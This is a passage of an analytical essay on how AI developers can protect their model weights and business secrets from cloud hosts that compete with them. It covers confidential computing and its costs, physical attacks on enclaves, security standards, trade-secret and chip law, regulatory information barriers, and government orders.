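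In 2026, Amazon added a component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart, along with a mathematical proof that the code does so. Wilson puts the proof at 330,000 lines. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes the hardware works correctly and so far covers only the main steps of starting, running and closing a virtual machine. At launch, the component was available only on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's newest general-purpose processor. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proof, so they could check its reasoning but would still have to trust its hardware.

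Nvidia offers confidential computing on its H100 chip and its successors. Google's cloud supports it on H100 machines, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts traffic between the GPUs in a server. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which the company says is in full production, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. If the provider can tamper with the machines, VentureBeat overstates the protection when it writes that customers can now verify their security cryptographically instead of relying on contracts with cloud providers.

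Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has published for outside researchers to inspect. The system protects users' requests from Apple. It doesn't have to protect a tenant's weights from a host, because Apple both runs the servers and chooses the models. An AI host could still publish its software for inspection in the same way. Google has a similar service, but *OpenPcc* describes the assurances of Google's service as difficult to verify.

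*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It points out that the system that guards users' requests can also guard the weights, so a thief would have to break that system to steal them.

### The cost in speed

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found that protection reduced the output of H100 chips by 4 to 8 percent when they answered requests. The loss shrank when the chips handled more requests at once.

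Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one eight-GPU server with protection on and off. With well-configured software, the performance loss was 1 to 3 percent. Standard software could lose 30 to 40 percent, mostly because protection made it wait for each new token to arrive from the GPU instead of preparing the next step in the meantime. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, but the ETH Zurich researchers' results for older chips aren't much higher.

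The loss also depends on answer length. With a fixed prompt, it fell from about 14 percent for 256-token answers to about 1 percent for 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more output.

| Work | Hardware | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests | H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |
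| Answering requests, well-configured software | Blackwell, up to eight GPUs | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, standard software | Blackwell, one GPU | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | Blackwell, eight GPUs | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Blackwell, eight GPUs | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |

Anthropic's bill from SpaceX will be about $37 billion a year, so a 3 percent loss would cost about $1.1 billion a year. In the earlier examples, removing the risk of theft was worth up to $200 million a year to a tenant that thought theft unlikely, and up to $2.5 billion to a more worried one. The first tenant would therefore do better without the protection, while the second would easily recover its cost if it worked perfectly.

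### Training is mostly unprotected

Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 40 billion parameters on a single server, whereas the leading developers train much larger models on thousands of servers. In protected mode, GPUs in different servers can't exchange data directly. The data has to pass through the servers' CPUs over an encrypted path, which carried about 10 gigabytes a second in the tests, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit network link can carry. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect on training across servers, but it could be severe.

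Vera Rubin should help within a rack, but a large training run needs many racks. A new industry standard would let protected GPUs and network cards exchange data directly, but Asad and Grunseid's equipment didn't support it yet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training out of their design.

If a tenant trains a model unprotected on a host's machines, the host can copy the checkpoints, and encrypting the finished weights won't undo that. A tenant could instead train at sites run by companies with no AI models of their own and send only encrypted weights to its rivals' data centers. The sites that Anthropic plans to lease from outside partners might suit this arrangement, if they have enough capacity for training.

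### When the attacker owns the building

In 2025, several academic teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat some of these protections. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology extracted secret keys from servers that used Intel's and AMD's protections. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to *Attestable Audit* (2026). An attacker with those keys could forge attestations, and a tenant's key server might then send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine. This also affected Nvidia's GPU protection, because it depends on the server's main processor.

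Intel and AMD replied that their products were never designed to withstand physical attacks, SecurityWeek reports. The security expert Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that such enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Many cloud customers can accept the chipmakers' position because they mainly fear hackers on the network or a dishonest administrator, but an AI developer whose host sells a rival model can't, because the host's staff can open the servers.

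According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, the design treats the server software run by the cloud company as untrusted but relies on the company not to attack the hardware. This is odd because the same company usually controls both.

Later research has mostly tried to keep attackers away from the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a full repair requires changing the processor's encryption circuits, so a software update won't fix chips already in use. It proposes that, in the meantime, an organization vouch for the machines it controls. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would add a signature from the cloud company to show that a server is in one of the company's guarded data centers. *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party with no reason to cheat run the hardware, and suggests cloud companies as natural candidates.

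These proposals would help a hospital worried about strangers tampering with a server. They do much less for Anthropic on Google's or SpaceX's machines, since the company vouching for the hardware would be the one Anthropic had reason to fear. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that cloud companies will behave to protect their reputations. When a tenant competes with its host, that assumption depends on whether the host would lose more from being caught than it would gain from stealing the weights.

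A dishonest host also has advantages over an outside attacker. It can choose the server and the time, report the machine as faulty, and work on it for as long as necessary. Every server that runs the model needs the same weights, so a single successful attack at any of the tenant's sites is enough to expose them.

Even so, imperfect protection makes theft harder to hide. An administrator who could otherwise copy the weights from a desk and call it routine maintenance would have to tamper with hardware, which takes different skills and may leave physical evidence. If protection raised the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two, the single-tenant host in the earlier example would have to gain about $17 billion from a theft to make it worthwhile, up from $3.3 billion.

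How far Anthropic relies on such hardware today isn't public. In November 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, but that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team access to the machines. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that Anthropic applied the same standard in every cloud but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Karnofsky replied that the Responsible Scaling Policy didn't cover this threat.

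Habryka thought it was a stretch to count a host's executives as "insiders", the group that Anthropic's policy partly excluded. Whoever was right about the wording, Anthropic wasn't promising that its security would stop a determined host. It has since replaced the policy with a new version, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

### The security a tenant would need

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers, a Level 1 system can stop amateurs, Level 3 deals with criminal groups and insiders, and Level 5 is for developers that state hackers have made a priority target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that for the top two levels, RAND requires protected hardware that resists physical attack, a decryption key that is created inside that hardware and never leaves it, and audited code.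 The 2025 findings suggest that widely used servers don't yet meet the first requirement.

A group of security specialists from AI developers, government and data center companies is drafting a detailed standard for Level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. It requires AI chips to control access to their own memory, encrypt their connections to other chips, and resist tampering wherever they hold readable data. Blackwell does not meet these requirements, partly because it depends on the server's main processor to isolate its memory.

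The draft also calls for guarded buildings, vetted staff who work in pairs, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. At one megabit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about three months to copy, compared with 13 minutes over the 10-gigabit link in the earlier example. Such a limit could work well against spies, but a host that owned the building might also employ the guards and control the device that enforced the limit.

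A tenant that competes with its host would therefore need both the draft's tamper-resistant chips and an inspector independent of the host to check the building. The tenant could post its own staff there, or the two companies could agree on an outside inspector who could visit unannounced. Neither would be easy in a data center shared with other tenants.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and warn that new security features take chipmakers years to develop. According to SecurityWeek, RAND's 2024 report also suggested that some of the necessary measures could take five years. If an intelligence explosion began sooner, tenants would have to rely on weaker hardware when their models were most worth stealing.

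### What encryption leaves in the host's hands

Even with perfect encryption, the host could learn a good deal about a tenant's work. If an encrypted file takes up two terabytes and the host guesses that each parameter takes one byte, it can infer that the model has about two trillion parameters. The volume of traffic suggests how many people are using the model, and long training runs show up in the host's records. A tenant can disguise some of this by adding meaningless data to its files and messages, though this uses extra storage and bandwidth. It can't hide how many machines it rents, because the host bills it for them.

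Know-how is also hard to encrypt. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to attack a developer's research insights. An enclave can hide training code while it runs, but not what the tenant's engineers tell the host's support staff.

Encryption doesn't stop the host from raising its prices or giving its newest chips to its own lab. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that cloud companies normally keep administrative controls that can shut down or reconfigure a customer's service, even when their staff can't read the data. Attestation may give the host another way to interrupt service. If the host updates a server's firmware without warning, the attestation changes, and a strict key server won't release the key until the tenant approves the new version.

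SpaceX could install flawless protection on every machine it rents to Anthropic and still take them all back in the spring of 2027 on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would keep its secrets but would have to find somewhere else to run its models.

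## What law, regulators and governments can enforce or override

A tenant whose host steals its model weights can sue, most simply for breach of contract, because hosts promise not to use customers' files for their own purposes. But a contract binds only the companies that signed it, so the tenant may have no contract claim against a rival that got the weights from the host. Standard cloud contracts also tend to cap the host's liability at about a year's fees and to exclude lost profits, which would make up most of a developer's losses from a theft. A tenant as large as Anthropic can try to negotiate better terms.

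### Layouts have a law of their own

Chip designers have an extra claim under the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. Congress passed it because a rival could photograph a chip's layers and copy in months what had taken years to design, and ordinary copyright didn't clearly cover the working parts of a product. A designer who registers the pattern of the layers within two years of first selling the chip can stop others from copying it, or selling chips that contain it, for ten years. Taiwan passed a similar law in 1995. A foundry that secretly made extra wafers of a customer's chip for itself would break such a law.

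The US act lets a rival copy a chip layout to study it and use what it learns in its own original layout. In the best-known case on the limits of that permission, Brooktree, a maker of display chips, sued AMD for copying a memory cell that was repeated thousands of times in Brooktree's chips. AMD produced records of more than two years of its own design work, but much of that work had gone into cells with fewer transistors, and AMD had adopted Brooktree's ten-transistor arrangement after re-examining Brooktree's chip. A jury awarded Brooktree about $25 million for the copying and for patent infringement, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1992. Few similar cases have reached a judgment since.

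Protection under the act starts only when the designer registers the layout or first sells the chip, and a leak does the most damage before then. Designers therefore rely mainly on trade-secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

No statute specifically protects model weights, but the weights of an unpublished model fit the definition of a trade secret well. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a developer could sue a host that copied its weights without consent, and a rival that used them knowing they had been copied that way. A court could order both to stop and award the developer its losses and the thief's gains. If the theft was deliberate, the court could award up to twice that amount on top. If a thief posted the weights online, the developer could still sue the thief but would struggle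 to stop everyone else from using them.

Copyright would solve that problem, but it probably does not cover a model's weights. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a computer-generated picture. Engineers write the training code and choose the data, but nobody chooses any of the trillion weights that training produces.

Congress could pass a law protecting model weights, modeled on the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, with a register of model fingerprints and a ban on running unauthorized copies. This would help against thieves who sell stolen models, but a host that used one only inside its own lab would be as hard to catch as before. The lack of a statute is therefore a smaller problem than the difficulty of getting evidence.

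### How a tenant could prove misuse

In an American court, a company that sues must first describe facts that make its claim plausible. In the next stage, called discovery, it can demand the other side's internal documents and question the other side's staff under oath. Discovery could force a host to produce its access logs and let experts examine its models. A tenant would have difficulty reaching discovery because the host holds nearly all the evidence. The tenant might get the facts it needs from a fingerprint match, if the host had released a suspicious model, or from an employee of the host who came forward.

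A well-written contract could make the host send the tenant a copy of each access record as the system creates it, so that nobody could edit the records later. It could treat a gap in the records as evidence against the host. It could also set a fixed payment for unauthorized access, so the tenant would not have to prove what the theft had cost. American courts enforce such payments if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a punishment.

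Damages add fairly little to the host's expected loss while discovery is unlikely. In the earlier example, a host with one tenant, paying $3.1 billion a month, expected to lose about $3.3 billion by stealing when the chance of discovery was one in ten. Suppose the contract added damages of a year's rent, about $37 billion, and the tenant could prove half the thefts it discovered. The expected loss would rise by 0.1 × 0.5 × $37 billion, or about $1.9 billion, to $5.2 billion. If inspections also raised the chance of discovery to one in two, the expected loss would rise to about $26 billion. A tenant with limited bargaining power should therefore probably ask for inspections before it asks for a higher cap on damages.

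Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for critical computing services to let the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect the supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all serve European banks on these terms, so they would struggle to argue that inspection is impossible. The act allows other kinds of assurance where an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers. Competing AI developers sharing a data center would have the same problem.

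Inspecting a host for theft would be harder than inspecting it for reliability, which is banks' main concern. Checking who opened the tenant's storage is straightforward, but finding out whether the host's own lab used a stolen model would mean examining the lab's training runs, which no host would show to a competitor. An independent auditor could examine both the storage access and the training runs, and report only whether it had found a problem. The auditor would hold secrets from both companies, so it would need its own information barrier.

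### The barrier around Cisco's chips

Regulators can also impose a barrier and appoint someone to check it, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did for a customer in the chip industry in 2017.

Broadcom had agreed to buy Brocade for $5.9 billion. Brocade and Cisco were the only two makers of fibre channel switches, which connect servers to storage in data centers. Broadcom supplied the custom chip that is the most complex part of Cisco's switches. It designed the chip with Cisco and had an outside foundry make it, so it knew a great deal about Cisco's future products. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, Broadcom could have used this knowledge to weaken Cisco as a competitor, or the two switch makers could have coordinated more easily, with higher prices as the likely result.

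The FTC's *Decision and Order* let Broadcom buy Brocade on conditions. Broadcom had to put the group that worked on Cisco's chips in a separate building, or in a secure section if no building was available, with a locked room for Cisco's hardware and a computer system that only authorized staff could use. Anyone who left the group after seeing Cisco's secrets could not work on Brocade's competing chips and switches for 12 months. Broadcom could use Cisco's information only to design, make and sell chips for Cisco. The protected information included release dates, forecasts and product plans as well as designs, so the order also covered hints that someone could pass on in conversation.

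The order also incorporated the confidentiality contracts that Cisco and Broadcom had already signed. Any breach of them became a breach of the order, so Cisco no longer had to enforce them alone. Broadcom couldn't change the contracts without the FTC's approval.

The FTC could choose an independent monitor with Broadcom's consent, which Broadcom couldn't unreasonably withhold. Broadcom had to pay the monitor and provide full access to its staff, records and buildings. The monitor would report to the FTC after 30 days, then every six months for two years, and then once a year. The monitor's term was five years from the purchase, which closed in November 2017, and the FTC could extend it. The order ends on August 17, 2027.

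Its largest gap is that the 12-month ban doesn't stop the head of Broadcom's custom chip division or the company's corporate officers from doing their usual jobs, although they still may not misuse what they know.

AI hosts could end up in the same position. A competition authority reviewing a deal such as SpaceX's merger with Cursor could ask for a separate team, a cooling-off period and a monitor. If the host built a rival product itself, as Arm did, the authority would have no deal to review and so could not use a review to ask for these conditions.

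### What Amazon knew about its sellers

Amazon sells goods on its website and lets other companies sell there too, often in competition with it. In 2019, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, began investigating whether Amazon used those sellers' private business data to help its own sales.

Amazon already had an internal policy that allowed staff to open confidential information only when their jobs required it. But the European Commission's *Cases AT.40462* (2022) states that every employee in Amazon's retail and marketplace businesses technically had access to the central system that held each seller's data. Amazon didn't show the policy to its sellers.

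The larger flow of information barely involved people. Software made most of the shop's decisions, using sellers' sales, prices, returns and page visits to choose which products to stock, what to charge and how many to order. Each seller could see only its own figures. These findings were preliminary, and Amazon disputed them. But they describe a failure that the studies of banks couldn't have detected, because no trader or manager had to pass information to anyone. At an AI host, a program that plans capacity or designs the next chip could use data from tenants' workloads in the same way, and its engineers might not think of this as using a customer's secrets.

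In December 2022 the European Commission accepted Amazon's promise not to use sellers' private data in its retail business, whether through staff or automated tools. The terms, as set out in CDE Almería's *Antitrust*, include an independent trustee to monitor Amazon and a channel for sellers' complaints. If Amazon breaks the promise, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its yearly revenue without proving a breach of competition law. Based on Amazon's 2024 revenue of $638 billion, the maximum fine would be about $64 billion. The data promise lasts five years, until the end of 2027.

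Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted a similar promise from Amazon in November 2023, and the Berlin firm Alcis Advisers monitors it, according to the CMA's *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*. Neither promise covers Amazon's cloud.

### Europe's rule for gatekeepers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) made the same idea a general rule in the EU. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that the European Commission designates because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Article 6(2), whose text the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, bars gatekeepers from using their business customers' private data to compete with them.

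For an AI developer, the rule would be broader than most cloud contracts. It covers the files a customer uploads and any data the gatekeeper can infer from the customer's activity, so it could reach the host's records of how many chips a tenant ran and for how long. The act's introductory notes apply the ban to cloud computing and to the gatekeeper as a whole, so Amazon couldn't avoid it by moving the data to another division. The notes also allow a gatekeeper to use combined data from many customers to provide related services, such as analytics.

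The rule may not cover unreleased models. The act protects businesses that use a platform in the course of serving their own customers. A developer that serves European users from Amazon's machines seems to qualify, but a host could argue that a secret training run is not yet part of serving customers.

The act also does little for the other promises. Article 6 requires fair conditions of access to app stores, search engines and social networks but doesn't list clouds, so a gatekeeper could apparently still give its own lab the newest chips. The article also bars disproportionate conditions for ending a service, and the EU's Data Act is due to abolish fees for switching clouds in January 2027. Both rules make it easier to leave a host, but that helps only if another host has enough capacity.

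By early December 2026, the European Commission hadn't designated any cloud service as a gatekeeper. It opened investigations of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in November 2025, and its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) sets out the provisional view that both should be designated. Neither meets the act's numerical thresholds, so the Commission relies on their size, their entrenched position and the difficulty of leaving them. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on November 30 that a decision was due within weeks and would add new conditions, which its sources didn't describe. The companies would then have six months to comply.

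Amazon says that it faces healthy competition and that the Data Act already regulates clouds, according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. Microsoft complains that the regulators are ignoring Google. The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*, which welcomes the designations, partly supports Microsoft's complaint by calling for an investigation of Google's cloud too. Neither Google nor SpaceX is under investigation, and leaving Google out would be a serious omission for AI developers that rent from it.

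The United States has no equivalent rule. The FTC (2025) has published a staff report on AI partnerships, but its newer inquiry does not address them. In October 2026, the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over harm to consumers, as Curi (2026) revealed in *Scoop*. The request covers safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry concerns whether the developers have harmed the public, not whether they need protection from the companies that host them.

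### Barriers or separate owners

Broadcom used both remedies when it bought Brocade. Business Insider's *Cisco is relieved the FTC stepped in to protect it* recounts that Broadcom wanted Brocade's storage business and sold its other networking businesses to avoid looking like a competitor to Broadcom's other customers. Broadcom kept the storage switches, which competed with Cisco's, and put them behind the barrier.

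Barriers are quick and fairly cheap to impose. The FTC's order came nine months after Broadcom announced the purchase. By contrast, the US government sued AT&T in 1974, partly because it controlled the local telephone lines that rival long-distance companies needed, and the company didn't split until 1984. A barrier also preserves useful cooperation, such as the work Google's AI lab does on Google's chips. A regulator can lift a barrier that proves unnecessary, but a divided company is hard to put back together.

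Separation has the advantage that it keeps working when nobody is watching, whereas a barrier may weaken once the monitor's term ends.

Britain tried a middle course with BT, which owned most of the country's telephone lines and competed with the broadband companies that rented them. From 2006, BT ran the lines through a division called Openreach, which had separate staff and a duty to treat all broadband companies equally. Rivals kept complaining, and in 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a separate company with its own board. This protects Openreach from interference better than keeping it as a division would, but BT still owns it and sets its overall budget, and the same shareholders profit from both businesses.

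An information barrier with a strong monitor could do much to protect model weights, but separate ownership would be much safer for launch dates, research ideas and the division of scarce chips. Regulators seem unlikely to order Amazon or Google to split on present evidence, since nobody has shown that either misused a tenant's secrets. An antitrust case as slow as AT&T's would come too late to help a developer worried about an intelligence explosion in the next few years.

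### When a government wants the customers' secrets

A supplier can treat all its customers alike and still have to obey a government. TSMC faced this problem in September 2021, when a chip shortage was stopping car factories and the US Department of Commerce sent the industry a questionnaire. The department asked chipmakers about their stocks, order backlogs and the three largest customers for each product. Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said she had other tools if companies didn't cooperate.

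The request alarmed people in Taiwan because foundries promise to keep their lists of customers and orders secret. TSMC answered by the November deadline, but it grouped its figures by product type and said it had disclosed no information about specific customers. The department accepted this, which shows that a supplier with some bargaining power can narrow a request, though not how TSMC would have responded to a binding order.

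Later US rules required more of foundries. In January 2025, after the discovery that TSMC had made parts of Huawei's AI processors, the Department of Commerce issued rules that presumed any advanced chip to be a restricted AI processor unless an approved company vouched for it, in some cases by confirming that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries had to look more closely at their customers' business and report on some customers to the government.

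AI hosts hold far more that a government might want than foundries do. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid warrant make an American cloud company hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A court can also forbid the company to tell the customer. In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

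Encryption can protect a tenant from government demands in a way that a host's promises can't. A host that can't read the weights can hand over only an encrypted file, so the government has to demand the key from the tenant. The tenant may still lose, but it knows about the demand and can contest it.

### When a government stops the supply

In 2019 Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, with about 14 percent of its revenue. In May 2020 the United States extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software. TSMC, which used both, took no new orders from Huawei and stopped shipping to it in mid-September, when the grace period ended.

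Huawei lost its supply of advanced phone processors within four months of the US order and couldn't replace it, because every other capable foundry also used American equipment. TSMC didn't break its promise of continued service, which has an exception for government bans. It also suffered little, because other customers took the capacity, and its revenue grew by about 31 percent that year. The order came from a foreign government, which shows that a supplier has to worry about any state that controls something it can't do without.

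Anthropic faced a similar threat in February 2026 because it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have large military contracts, so the statement, taken literally, would have forced them to stop hosting Claude, and Anthropic would have lost most of its computers.

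The hosts read the designation more narrowly. After the formal notice arrived in March, Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Department of Defense, and Google and Amazon took much the same position. Anthropic had also argued for this reading, and it challenged the designation in court.

The order tested the hosts' neutrality, and they passed. All three could have used it as an excuse to weaken a competitor. But they also had money at stake, since Amazon and Google owned shares in Anthropic and all three earned fees from selling Claude. A host with no such stake, or one that depended more on military contracts, might have been more cautious.

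In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's models. Such a rule is less open to interpretation than a minister's statement. A host that resells a restricted model has to apply the restriction whatever its contract with the developer says. Renting from several hosts doesn't avoid the restriction, because the same law binds all American hosts, and Anthropic's four main hosts are all American. Nscale is British, but it too depends on Nvidia's chips, which the United States can also restrict.

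### What a host can promise against its own state

No host can credibly promise to disobey the law where it operates, because its managers live there and the government can seize the building. In the United States, the government may also be able to move a tenant down the queue, since the Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize orders needed for national defense.

A host can promise to resist government orders. In April 2025, Microsoft said it would go to court against any government's order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. An AI developer could ask its host for the same commitment, along with promises to warn it of any demand where the law allows, to hand over no more than the order requires, and to keep its machines running until a court has ruled. These promises give the developer time, and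 a few weeks may be enough to move encrypted weights to another site if it has already rented one.

If one neutral host served all the leading developers, a government could reach every model with a single order. Developers could instead spread their models over hosts in several countries. That would make it harder for any one government to switch a model off, but more governments and hosts could try to take a copy.
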